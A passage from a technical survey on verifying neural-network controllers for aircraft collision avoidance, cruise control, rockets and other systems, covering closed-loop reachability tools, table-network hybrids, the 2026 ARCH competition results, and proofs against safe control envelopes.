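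The study tested ten encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, which use 5 of the 45 networks. In each, the speeds and headings are fixed and the ownship can start anywhere in an area of 10,000 by 400 feet. The networks issue an advisory every two seconds. Two tools, nnenum and NNV, found the ownship safe in all ten encounters. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter and NNV about 39 hours. In the conference version of the study, *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, NNV had handled starting areas of at most 200 by 200 feet.

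Part of nnenum's speed comes from splitting sets only when necessary. It also replaces the nonlinear plant with a local linear model derived from simulations, whereas NNV encloses the nonlinear motion itself. A strict safety proof with nnenum would need a bound on the linear model's error.

These ten results do not conflict with the collisions Bak and Tran found, because none of the ten encounters combines a very slow ownship with a very fast intruder. The slowest ownship flies at 100 feet per second, but the intruder in that encounter flies at only 200.

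The study also shows that a tiny difference in this loop can lead to different advisories. NNV and nnenum run the same networks but calculate the aircraft's motion slightly differently. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared the two tools on 1,000 random simulations per encounter. In eight of the ten encounters, the ownship's positions in the two tools differed by less than a foot. In the head-on encounter they differed by up to about 270 feet, and when the intruder approached from behind, by up to about 1,100 feet. In both of these encounters, the tools produce different advisories at some step. A replacement network can also produce a different advisory, however close its scores are to the original's.

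*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) had already used forward analysis to give a complete proof for HorizontalCAS, a simpler, open-source system modelled on an early version of ACAS Xu. According to Bak and Tran, this took 227 processor hours and 74 million cells, with both speeds fixed. At the same speeds, their backward search proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 61 seconds on 128 processors, which is at most 2.2 processor hours. The comparison is not quite fair because the backward proof assumes rounded inputs and perfect conditions, while the earlier method can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and slow pilots.

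### Ten seconds of VerticalCAS

The 2026 ARCH competition included a closed-loop test of VerticalCAS. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending towards it. The aircraft will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds. They must be more than 100 feet apart vertically at the end of each of the first ten seconds. For most advisories, the pilot can choose between several accelerations. Tools may simplify this by always using the middle value, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

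Sasaki and colleagues report the following verdicts:

| Initial descent rate | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Verified | Verified |
| 22.5 ft/s | Verified | Falsified |
| 25.5 ft/s | Falsified | Falsified |
| 28.5 ft/s | Falsified | Falsified |

The tools CORA and CROWN-Reach gave the same eight verdicts, and JuliaReach gave the same four verdicts for the middle acceleration. No verdict took more than 0.4 seconds.

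Ten steps are easy to verify here because the networks are small and the set of states never grows. The initial descent rate and the remaining time have exact values, and the altitudes span only four feet. In the cases it verified, CROWN-Reach confirmed at every step that all states in the set receive the same advisory. They therefore have the same acceleration, so the altitude range moves up or down but stays four feet wide.

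No advisory could have prevented the failures at 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, so they can't be used to judge the networks. The strongest acceleration the benchmark allows is a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. Suppose the intruder starts 129 feet below, and the pilot, initially descending at 25.5 feet per second, pulls up this hard from the first moment. After two seconds, the vertical distance is 129 − 51 + 21.5 = 99.5 feet, which already breaks the rule.

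At 22.5 feet per second, the outcome depends on how hard the pilot accelerates. If the networks' advisory from the start is to stop descending, the middle acceleration leaves 103.8 feet after three seconds and the weakest leaves 97.7.

A falsified case is not a collision either, since the aircraft are still well apart horizontally. The ten steps end 15 seconds before they lose that separation, so a verified case does not cover the most dangerous part of the encounter. Covering it would take more steps, or a proof without a time limit. Fixing the acceleration also leaves out most of the pilot's choices. With three options at each of the ten steps, there are up to 3¹⁰ (about 59,000) possible sequences.

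### Keeping the table where the network differs

If the networks have to match the table exactly, engineers can keep the table's entries wherever the match fails. Damour and colleagues (2021) built such a hybrid of networks and table for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, they divided the state space into boxes along the table's grid lines. For each box, a verifier checked whether every advisory the network can give there agrees with the table. A fast tool based on over-approximation checked the boxes first, and slower solvers handled those it left undecided.

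The table entries for boxes without a proof of agreement go into a stored extract called the safety net. In flight, the controller uses the table entry if the current state lies in one of these boxes, and otherwise runs the network. Damour and colleagues tested this for aircraft at the same altitude with fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, which gave 304,000 boxes. For the two networks they selected, the safety nets took up only 162 and 39 kilobytes.

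If the table and the hybrid give the same advisory in every state, an aircraft starting in the same state follows the same path under either one, so there is no drift. The growth bound stays zero however large the growth factor is, because each step adds no new error. The hybrid can still differ from the table at the edges between advisories if the corners of a box have different advisories and the check accepts any of them.

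The hybrid is therefore as safe as the table and will reproduce any collision the table allows. The match is still useful for certification, because aviation standards expect engineers to verify software against a complete specification. A neural network normally lacks one, but here the table can serve as the specification. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* develops a certification argument for the ACAS Xu case.

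Christensen and colleagues have since published open-source versions for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They run the network at every grid point, rather than using a verifier, and store the points where it disagrees with the table. Their best networks have three to five hidden layers and match the table at no less than 97 per cent of the points. The networks and stored exceptions together need almost 1,000 times less space than the HorizontalCAS table and over 10 times less than the VerticalCAS table.

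This simpler check guarantees agreement only at the grid points. To extend the guarantee to every state, the controller could round its input to the nearest grid point, as the original ACAS Xu table does. If the networks disagreed with the full table at 3 per cent of its 120 million grid points, there would be 3.6 million exceptions to store, six times the number of weights and biases in all 45 networks. At five bytes each, the exceptions would still take up only 18 megabytes.

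## Verifying the replacement from scratch: the 2026 competition systems

Matching a network to the controller it replaces is worth the effort only if the new closed loop is too hard to verify on its own. A direct proof needs the plant's equations, the new network, a set of starting states and a written safety requirement. It doesn't use the original controller, so it doesn't matter how much the two systems diverge. The success of a direct proof depends largely on how many steps a tool can follow before its computed sets become too large.

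### An approximation at every step

Closed-loop tools alternate between enclosing the network's commands and enclosing the plant's next states. For the plant step, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* treats the command as an extra state variable that stays constant between readings.

To enclose the network, a tool usually replaces it with a linear or polynomial function of the state plus an error range. Suppose the vat's excess temperature lies between −1 and 3 degrees, so that its controller u = ReLU(0.5·x) may be on or off. Two parallel lines around the ReLU give

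u = 0.375·x + 0.1875, plus or minus 0.1875.

The next state is then 0.825·x − 0.1875, plus or minus 0.1875, so it lies between −1.2 and 2.475. The true range is −1.2 to 2.1.

The tool has in effect replaced the controller with a linear one that is epsilon-equivalent to it on this range, with epsilon = 0.1875. The error carries over to the next step, where the tool multiplies it by about 0.86 and adds a new error of about 0.20. After two steps, the state is uncertain by 0.36 in either direction, in addition to varying with the starting state.

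Direct verification therefore also has to deal with an approximate controller whose errors accumulate, but for the rocket it handles them better than the growth bound does. The linear part keeps its sign, so the old error is multiplied by 0.86 instead of the growth bound's 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7. The tool also computes a new epsilon for each set, which can be much smaller than one for the controller's whole operating region.

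Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, verified a car's cruise controller by approximating it with a smaller network. The original had five layers of 20 neurons, and the replacement had two layers of five. They merged the two networks into one that gives both the same input, and used it to show that their commands differ by at most 1.02. At each of 300 steps, they computed the small network's possible commands, widened that range to cover the original's, and used the wider range to compute the plant's possible next states. Using the smaller network reduced the running time from 12.4 to 1.1 seconds.

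An error of 1.02 is large compared with the braking command of −2 for the car in front. The proof succeeds because the cars start at least 83 metres apart and the rule requires about 52. A constant error of 1.02 would shift the car's position by less than 5 metres in the three seconds the proof covers.

The published formula contains an error: it widens the range of commands by only half the largest difference between the two networks' outputs. If the original network's output were always 1 higher than the small network's, the range would have to widen by the full 1. The cruise-control example probably has a large enough safety margin to allow for this correction.

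*Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) adds the error to the states instead of the commands. The original controller is slow to analyse because it solves an optimisation problem for each command. The method computes boxes for the loop with a network replacing that controller, then enlarges each box by a limit on how far the two loops' trajectories can separate, so the result is only as tight as that limit.

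### A box that rotates

Sets can swell even when the controller's approximation is perfect. Take a closed loop whose state (x, y) turns by 45 degrees around the origin at every step:

next x = (x − y)/√2

next y = (x + y)/√2

Both coordinates start between −1 and 1, so the starting set is a square. After one step, the square stands on one corner, and its corners are still √2, or about 1.41, from the origin. A tool that stores only a range for each coordinate has to enclose it in an upright square from −1.41 to 1.41. The second step turns this larger square, and the new enclosure runs from −2 to 2, although the true set after two steps is the original square.

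The tool can fix this by storing a formula for the current state in terms of the starting state. If the loop starts at (a, b), it is at ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2) after one step and at (−b, a) after two. Since a and b lie between −1 and 1, the tool gets the exact range for each coordinate after two steps, which is −1 to 1.

Now suppose that approximating the controller adds an unknown error of up to 0.1 to each coordinate at each step.

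| Step | Largest coordinate, boxes only | Largest coordinate, formula in the starting state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.24 |
| 8 | 19.6 | 1.97 |

With the formula, the errors still add up, but the tool no longer enlarges the whole set at every step. However, each step adds two new unknowns, so the formula gets longer. After many steps, a tool has to combine the smaller terms into a box, which brings back some of the enlargement.

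*POLAR-Express* (2023) states that a tight result for neural controllers requires tracking these dependencies both around the loop and from one time step to the next.

The four tools in the 2026 ARCH competition keep this dependence in different ways:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, sets whose points are polynomial functions of a few bounded variables, so they can have curved edges.
- CROWN-Reach computes linear bounds on the network with the method behind alpha-beta-CROWN. It combines them with Taylor models of the plant, which are polynomials plus an error range.
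- JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but encloses the network with zonotopes.
- immrax can follow a box's lower and upper limits as a single trajectory of a larger system, as Jafarpour and colleagues do. It can also use polytopes, which fit a rotated set better than boxes.

### What the tools could verify in 2026

At least one tool settled ten of the 12 benchmarks completely, by proving the requirement or finding a violation. The table gives the running times that Sasaki and colleagues report for successful proofs. A dash means the tool has no listed result.

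| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | Undecided | – |
| Spacecraft docking | Undecided | – | Undecided | – |
| Cart-pole | 227 s, smaller start only | Undecided | – | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | 412 s | 135 s | Not verified | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |

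The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and its controller has to bring it to a given altitude within five seconds. Its starting position and velocity can vary by 0.4 in each of six variables. CROWN-Reach proved that the controller meets the requirement only after cutting the starting set into 1,024 pieces, and took about 100 times as long as CORA. JuliaReach succeeded only when the six variables started within 0.004 of zero, which is a hundredth of the range in each variable and a trillionth of the starting set's volume.

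In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaching another must keep its speed below a limit that gets stricter as the two get closer. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to the nonlinear limit. The CORA team found that the computed set "explodes over time", although simulations looked stable. The starting set also leaves almost no room for error, since in its worst corner the spacecraft moves at 0.396 when the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of starting velocities, which lowers the worst starting speed to 0.198.

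The cart-pole controller must balance a pole on a moving cart. After eight seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must stay within 0.001 of their targets for two more seconds. CORA proved this after shrinking the starting range of each of the four variables to 40 per cent of its original width, so the proof covers about 2.6 per cent of the original starting set by volume.

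A proof for cart-pole has to cover 500 control steps, while the other benchmarks need at most 50. All the networks are also small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The rocket controllers that Habeeb and colleagues trained have up to 1,600 neurons and would need at least 1,500 steps to land. The rocket model is much simpler, with linear equations and two state variables, so the competition results don't rule out a direct proof, but they give little reason to expect it to be routine.

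The verdicts have hardly changed since the 2025 competition, which used the same benchmarks, but JuliaReach became much faster. One double-pendulum proof, for example, took 14 minutes instead of 40.

immrax solves a slightly different problem because it assumes that the controller acts continuously instead of holding each command until the next reading. This can change the verdict. The other three tools proved that a pendulum controller with a reading every 0.05 seconds meets its requirement, but immrax found that the same network fails when it acts continuously. A change in the control period can therefore invalidate a safety proof even if the network stays the same.

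### Two controllers for one robot

The navigation benchmark is close to a controlled experiment on what makes a replacement hard to verify, because its two controllers differ only in their training. In both cases, a small robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. The controllers share the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the same plant, starting set and requirement. The standard controller learned from individual states, while the robust one learned from whole sets of states at a time.

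CORA took 412 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one, a factor of about 180. CROWN-Reach took six times as long for the standard controller as for the robust one, and had to split the starting set into 640 pieces instead of 25. JuliaReach could verify only the robust controller.

The two networks have equal numbers of neurons, so the difference must come from how they react to small changes in the state. A controller whose commands change abruptly needs a larger error range in its linear approximation, and nearby states then spread further apart. The factor of 180 comes from a single pair of networks, so it is not a general estimate. Still, engineers who are going to retrain a controller anyway may save more work by training it for verification than by comparing it with the old one.

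One can also choose a type of controller that is easier to analyse. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* uses controllers that divide their inputs into finitely many cells and are equivalent to logic circuits. A tool can then look up the commands instead of bounding the values of neurons. If a proof over several steps fails, the method identifies which commands must change and patches the circuit locally.

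### Why faster control is harder to verify

Reading the state more often usually improves control, because the controller can correct a deviation sooner. But it also gives the verifier more steps to compute over the same period, so more error can accumulate unless the error per step shrinks in proportion. An error in the command has less effect, because each command acts for a shorter time, but the error from redrawing the set of possible states may not shrink enough to offset the extra steps.

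The rotating box shows this. Suppose it makes a quarter turn, and the tool encloses it in a new upright box at every step.

| Steps in a quarter turn | Enlargement of the box |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.76 |
| 90 | 4.68 |

The motion is the same in every row, so the extra size comes only from enclosing the set more often.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, measured a stronger effect on a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. They divided the aircraft's sideways position and heading into a 128 by 128 grid of cells. For each cell, they computed which cells the aircraft could be in at the next reading. They then worked backwards from the states off the runway to find the cells from which the aircraft can never leave the runway.

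| Readings per second | Share of cells found safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |

The loss comes from rounding to whole cells. On a strip 20 metres wide, a cell is about 16 centimetres across. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second with a heading error of 10 degrees drifts sideways by 87 centimetres in a second, or less than a centimetre between readings at 100 readings per second. But even that small drift makes a set that fills one cell touch the next, and the analysis then has to include all of the next cell. After one second, the computed set can extend 100 cells, or 16 metres, to the side.

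ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues therefore treated the controller as acting continuously. In each cell, they replaced it with a linear model plus an error range, so that CORA could analyse the system as ordinary differential equations. With this method, they found 84 per cent of the cells safe.

However, they had only estimated the error ranges, so they still had to prove that the network never leaves them. This is an epsilon-equivalence check between a network and a linear controller on a small region. The tools nnenum and alpha-beta-CROWN each left about 80 per cent of the cells undecided, even though alpha-beta-CROWN had up to 12 hours per query. In a few other cells, the network exceeded the estimated range by about 5 per cent. Widening every range by a tenth lowered the share of safe cells only to 83 per cent. Until the missing checks are completed, this figure is an estimate, as are the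 figures for fixed frequencies, which rely on the same kind of range.

### Proofs without a time limit

Following a loop step by step proves safety only up to the last step checked. The control tutorial by Li and colleagues shows how to use alpha-beta-CROWN to prove properties that hold indefinitely. Users write the plant, the controller and the condition to prove as one function, and the tool checks the function's sign over a box of states.

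To prove stability, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. If V falls by at least a fixed fraction at every step, the system settles at the resting point. The region where V is below some level ρ usually has a curved edge, but the tool accepts only boxes. Li and colleagues therefore draw a box around the region and check that every state x in the box meets one of two conditions:

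- V(x) is at least ρ, so x lies outside the region.
- V falls by the required fraction in the next step, and the next state is still in the box.

A system that starts in the region can then never leave it. The proof requires checking only one step, so no error accumulates, however long the system runs. A high control frequency can still make the proof harder, because V falls less in a shorter step, leaving less room for approximation error.

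V is often another neural network, and finding it is difficult. The tutorial by Li and colleagues describes how to train V together with the controller, using the verifier's bounds to guide training. For a two-dimensional quadrotor, this produced a model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. The tutorial also covers barrier functions, which prove that a system stays in a safe region without requiring it to settle, and systems with outside disturbances.

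Another check in the tutorial proves contraction, meaning that the distance between any two nearby states shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. The tutorial does not compare controllers, but this property would solve the main problem with the rocket's growth bound. For the vat at positive temperatures, a contraction factor of 0.7 and an epsilon of 0.1 guarantee that the gap never exceeds a third of a degree. The contraction proof concerns only the original loop, so engineers could reuse it for every replacement and check only epsilon-equivalence each time. Both loops must stay in the region where contraction and epsilon-equivalence hold. In general, the distance used in the proof also has weights that depend on the state, so engineers would have to convert epsilon and the safety margin to that measure.

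The tutorial's basic method for step-by-step analysis computes a new box at each step, which would make the rotating square swell. Users can avoid this by writing several steps as one function. For two rotations, the bounds would then be exact, because the tool does not need to approximate linear operations.

### Dividing a rocket into subsystems

Dividing a large closed loop into parts may make it manageable. *Verification of Low-Dimensional Neural Network Control* (Grönqvist and Rantzer, 2023) considers a neural network that lands a rocket with nonlinear, continuous-time dynamics, and splits the system into subsystems with few state variables, connected in a feedback loop. One subsystem covers altitude and has two state variables, as many as Habeeb and colleagues' whole rocket model.

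Each subsystem gets a contract that bounds its behaviour as long as the other subsystems' influence on it stays within certain limits. Grönqvist and Rantzer used worst-case simulations to verify the altitude subsystem on its own. They then combined the contracts to prove that the full system does not crash. Their argument resembles the small-gain theorem, under which a feedback loop is stable if a disturbance returns smaller after one pass around it.

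This approach could also help with replacements, because if a new network controls only one subsystem and still meets the same contract, the proofs for the other subsystems remain valid. But each contract has to allow for every influence within its limits, including combinations that never occur in the full system, so a safe controller may fail to meet its contract.

### Running both loops together

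Engineers can also find out how far two loops separate by treating them as one larger system that contains both states, which start equal. The gap is then the difference between two parts of the larger system's state. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* describes this technique, called self-composition, for a network rather than for whole loops.

Suppose both vats start at the same unknown temperature s, between 8 and 10 degrees above target. A tool that keeps the dependence on s finds the exact gap:

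| Minute | Original | Replacement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7·s | 0.7·s + 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.49·s | 0.49·s + 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.343·s | 0.343·s + 0.219 | 0.219 |

With separate boxes, the original loop's temperature after one minute is between 5.6 and 7 degrees, and the replacement's is between 5.7 and 7.1. Subtracting one box from the other gives a gap of up to 1.5 degrees, because it compares loops that started at different temperatures. This gap already exceeds the old proof's safety margin of one degree.

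A joint analysis includes everything needed to verify the replacement directly, but it also has to handle a second network and twice as many state variables. When there is a written safety requirement, it therefore makes sense to try the direct proof first. The joint analysis is more useful when the requirement is the original's behaviour, for instance because engineers trust it after years of operation. None of the 12 competition benchmarks covers the gap between two loops.

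Control theorists have studied this gap with other methods. *Identification of nonlinear controllers from data* (2013) models the deviation between a loop with the original controller and one with a learned controller as its own dynamical system. Under the paper's conditions, disturbances and approximation errors affect this deviation much as they affect the output of the learned loop. The bounds depend on Lipschitz constants, so they can be loose for steep networks.

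In *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2022) compare a neural loop with a trusted reference loop. Both loops start from the same state, so the gap between them starts at zero. Zenati and colleagues split the difference between the two commands into the network's reaction to the gap and its error at the reference loop's current output. The less computationally demanding conformance check for the rocket used a similar split but bounded the reaction by its size alone.

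Zenati and colleagues instead write the reaction as a slope times the gap, which keeps the sign that the rocket's growth bound loses. Their plant can also include uncertain parts, such as time delays or dynamics missing from the model. They bound the worst-case gap using a Lyapunov function and inequalities that limit the uncertain parts, and apply the method to a robot arm and an Apollo lander.

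The slope formula assumes a differentiable network, so ReLU networks, which have kinks, would need a modified argument. Zenati and colleagues bound both the total squared gap over time and its peak, relative to the combined size of the two loops' outputs. To carry over a safety proof, engineers would have to multiply the peak bound by a limit on that combined size, then compare the result with the safety margin.

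## Vertical collision avoidance: checking each step against a proved safe envelope

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) keep errors from building up over the steps by checking a network against a control envelope, a rule for which actions are safe in which states. The method first requires a proof that any controller that follows the rule keeps the system safe for all time. A single open-loop check must then show that the network chooses only permitted actions in the relevant states. Neither the proof nor the check involves the original controller.

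### An envelope for a braking train

Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, use a train as their example. It travels at speed v and has a distance d left before a point that it must not pass. At least once every T seconds, its controller chooses between accelerating at a rate A and braking at a rate B. A braking train needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop, so it can still avoid the point as long as

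d > v²/(2B).

This condition is the invariant: if it holds now and the controller follows the envelope, it will always hold. The envelope permits braking in every such state, but it permits acceleration only if

d > v·T + A·T²/2 + (v + A·T)²/(2B).

The first two terms on the right are the distance the train covers while accelerating for T seconds. The last term is its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then.

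To prove that one step preserves the invariant, suppose the train accelerates for T seconds. Subtracting the distance covered from both sides of the second condition gives the invariant for the new distance and speed. At any earlier moment the train has covered less distance and gained less speed, so the invariant holds then too. If the train brakes for t seconds instead, it covers v·t − B·t²/2, and its stopping distance shrinks by the same amount. The invariant therefore holds after either action, and by induction after any number of steps. Since a stopping distance is never negative, d stays above zero.

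If A and B are 1 metre per second squared and T is one second, a train at 20 metres per second needs 200 metres to stop and may accelerate if it has more than 241 metres left. If it accelerates with 250 metres left, one second later it has 229.5 metres left and needs 220.5 to stop. That is too little room to accelerate for another second, so it must brake. The rule depends only on the current distance and speed, so no error carries over from earlier steps.

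Now take a very simple network that computes the score d − 12·v − 1 and accelerates when the score is positive. It violates the envelope if some state meets all three of these conditions:

- d > v²/2, so the state satisfies the invariant.
- d > 12·v + 1, so the network accelerates.
- d ≤ v²/2 + 2·v + 1, so the envelope forbids acceleration.

No such state exists for speeds up to 20 metres per second. At 22 metres per second, one exists with 270 metres left, but the envelope allows acceleration only with more than 287 metres left. If the train accelerates, a second later it has 247.5 metres left and needs 264.5 to stop.

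Teuber and colleagues allow engineers to limit the check to the network's training range. The proof then covers only runs that stay in that range. Something else, such as a speed limiter, would have to keep this train below 20 metres per second.

### From the proof to a query

The method, called VerSAILLE, starts from a proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The safety statement has the form

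start → [(controller; motion)*] safe.

The statement means that from every permitted starting state, the system is safe after any number of rounds of control and motion. Engineers prove it for the envelope with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. An existing technique, ModelPlex, then derives a formula that holds only when the envelope permits a given command in a given state. The query for the network combines the invariant with the negation of this formula, as in the train's three conditions.

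If a sound verifier shows that no input satisfies the query, the safety statement also holds with the network as the controller. Teuber and colleagues prove this by induction, as for the train. Their proof represents the network as a program in the logic, but the theorem prover never has to analyse the network's neurons.

### Curves and combinations of conditions

Most network verifiers cannot handle such queries directly, because the conditions contain squares and combine many cases with "and" and "or". So Teuber and colleagues developed Mosaic, which breaks each query into linear queries that nnenum can check.

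Mosaic bounds each curve above and below with straight line segments. For speeds from 0 to 20, the curve v²/2 lies on or below the line 10·v. Replacing the curve with this line in the train's third condition gives d ≤ 12·v + 1, which contradicts the second condition. The linear query therefore already proves the network safe on this range.

If the network accelerated whenever d > 11·v + 1, only some solutions to the linear query would be real violations. For example, accelerating at 10 metres per second with 115 metres left is safe because the envelope requires only 71 metres, but accelerating at 19 metres per second with 215 metres left is a violation because the envelope requires 219.5 metres.

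To separate real violations from false ones, Mosaic finds the whole region around each counterexample where no neuron's sum changes sign. In that region, it replaces the network with a single linear formula and gives the original nonlinear conditions to a solver for nonlinear arithmetic, with only one unknown per network input. This step makes the method complete as well as sound for ReLU networks.

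Writing out every combination of "and" and "or" for one collision-avoidance network could produce up to 39 trillion separate queries, many of them about the same inputs. Mosaic reduced the number to about 19,000 by dividing the inputs into tiles that do not overlap, then collecting all the forbidden outputs for each tile into one query.

None of six general solvers could handle the whole problem at once, even for a cruise controller with 256 neurons. Three timed out after 12 hours, one ran out of memory and two returned "unknown". Teuber and colleagues' tool N³V, which implements Mosaic, found violations in 87 seconds and verified a retrained version in 124 seconds.

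### Safe climbs and descents

For collision avoidance, Teuber and colleagues reused an envelope that Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues had proved safe for the table-based ACAS X in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016). The envelope permits a new advisory only if following it forever would prevent a near mid-air collision, even if the pilot responds as weakly as the rules allow. Such a collision can occur with up to 100 feet of vertical separation. Continuing the current advisory is always permitted, just as braking is for the train.

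For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Its pilot must accelerate at a quarter of gravity or more. After t seconds, if the aircraft has reached the target rate, it has gained at least 25·t − 39 feet. It needs to gain more than 100 feet before the two lose horizontal separation, so the advisory is safe if they have at least 5.6 seconds left.

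Teuber and colleagues tested VerticalCAS networks with six hidden layers of 45 neurons, larger than those Habeeb and colleagues compared. They checked eight of the nine networks, leaving out the one used after a "clear of conflict" advisory. In these checks, the intruder flies level, up to 8,000 feet above or below the other aircraft, and the two have between 6 and 40 seconds left.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Counterexample regions |
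|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

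In one counterexample, the ownship is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the network then advises it to descend at the same rate. Six seconds later, the two aircraft have a near mid-air collision. Since the invariant held before the reversal, continuing to climb would have prevented the near collision.

The number of regions does not show how much of the input space is unsafe, because the regions differ in size. Some regions may also be false alarms in practice. The designers of ACAS X told Jeannin and colleagues that this envelope was too restrictive, since a later advisory can often correct an earlier one. Jeannin and colleagues therefore also defined "safeable" advisories, which are acceptable if a later advisory can still prevent the collision.

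Networks of this size also fail under the more lenient rule. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues approximated the curved boundaries of the safeable regions with straight lines and ran 42,032 queries with the verifier Reluplex (*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, 2019). About 9 per cent produced a counterexample, most often with the advisory "clear of conflict". Teuber and colleagues ignored that advisory. They found that linear approximation alone could not prove the "do not climb" network safe, because it left false counterexamples that only the nonlinear solver could rule out.

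The two successful proofs do not show that the whole system is safe, because after the next advisory it may switch to one of the six networks that failed. A partial search with climbing and descending intruders also found counterexamples for both networks that had passed.

### Controllers that passed their tests

The cruise controller with 256 neurons chose unsafe actions on about 3 per cent of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes. Teuber and colleagues retrained it twice, starting about 13 per cent of the training runs in the counterexample regions. They then proved the new network safe for trips of any length, except when the car was less than 0.08 distance units behind the one in front and their speeds were nearly equal. A backup controller with emergency braking could cover those states. The envelope and its proof stayed the same.

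Teuber and colleagues also tried four tools that follow the loop step by step, testing them on 0.009 per cent of the cruise controller's states. One tool, NNV, took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second, and the other three could not prove that.

Ordinary testing missed many of the violations. A network steered an airship through random wind for 30,000 test steps without crashing, but the verifier found unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The dangerous sequences of gusts were too rare to show up in the tests.

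In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) report a similar result for a car on a motorway. The verifier found 14,917 counterexample regions for their first network. They then trained a smaller network with more emergency braking by other cars, and it had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. The verifier still found 11,059 counterexample regions for this network, and simulations started from them produced thousands of crashes.

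### What a replacement needs

Once an envelope has been proved safe, each new network needs only an open-loop check against it and does not have to resemble the old network. Suppose a second train controller accelerates only when d > 20·v + 1. At 20 metres per second with 300 metres left, the first controller accelerates and the second brakes. Their commands differ as much as possible, and the two trains may end up far apart, but both controllers satisfy the envelope at speeds up to 20 metres per second.

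Similarity between the two networks can still save work if the original stays within the envelope by a margin. The vat stays below its danger line of 11 degrees if the controller always cools by more than 1.2·x − 11. The original's cooling of 0.5·x exceeds this by at least 3.3 degrees at every reading below 11. Any replacement whose cooling is within 3.3 degrees of the original's on equal inputs therefore also keeps the vat below 11 degrees indefinitely.

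For this proof, epsilon-equivalence with epsilon = 3.3 is enough. The envelope covers every state below 11 degrees, so we can compare the two controllers at whatever state the replacement has reached. The growth bound has to compare them at different states, and it exceeded the safety margin in the fourth minute even with epsilon = 0.1.

A network that fails the check may still be usable with a runtime monitor, which replaces forbidden commands with a safe fallback. When the car in front braked hard, a car controlled by Prebet and colleagues' first network crashed in 99.6 per cent of 1,000 runs, but it never crashed with a monitor.

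### What the envelope costs

Finding the envelope is often the hardest part. Kabra and colleagues write that it takes insight and creativity, and that most initial designs need fixing before a proof succeeds. Their tool CESAR can derive some envelopes automatically, including the train's, by treating control as a game against an adversary and computing the states from which the controller can always win. Engineers can often adapt an existing proof. For example, *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) transfers the ACAS X safety proof to a different formula for the same safe region.

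The proof also depends on the plant model. The ACAS X envelope that Teuber and colleagues used assumes that the aircraft fly head-on at constant relative horizontal speed, that the intruder's vertical speed never changes and that the pilot reacts immediately. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions weaken the guarantee, and they also prove versions that allow a delayed reaction. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) goes further by letting the intruder make its own decisions. Engineers who adopt a different envelope have to recheck every network against it.

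Prebet and colleagues found that the command "brake" could mean different things in the specification and the simulator. By default, the simulator's command lowered a target speed by 5, so a car at speed 10 with a target of 20 would accelerate to 15. An envelope proved on the assumption that braking always slows the car does not apply to such a system, so they changed the setting and trained new networks.

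The proof covers safety but not performance. A train controller that always brakes satisfies the envelope, but the train may never reach its station. If the replacement also has to match the original's travel time, energy use or number of alerts, engineers must test or prove that separately.

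## Predictive controllers replaced by networks: error treated as a disturbance

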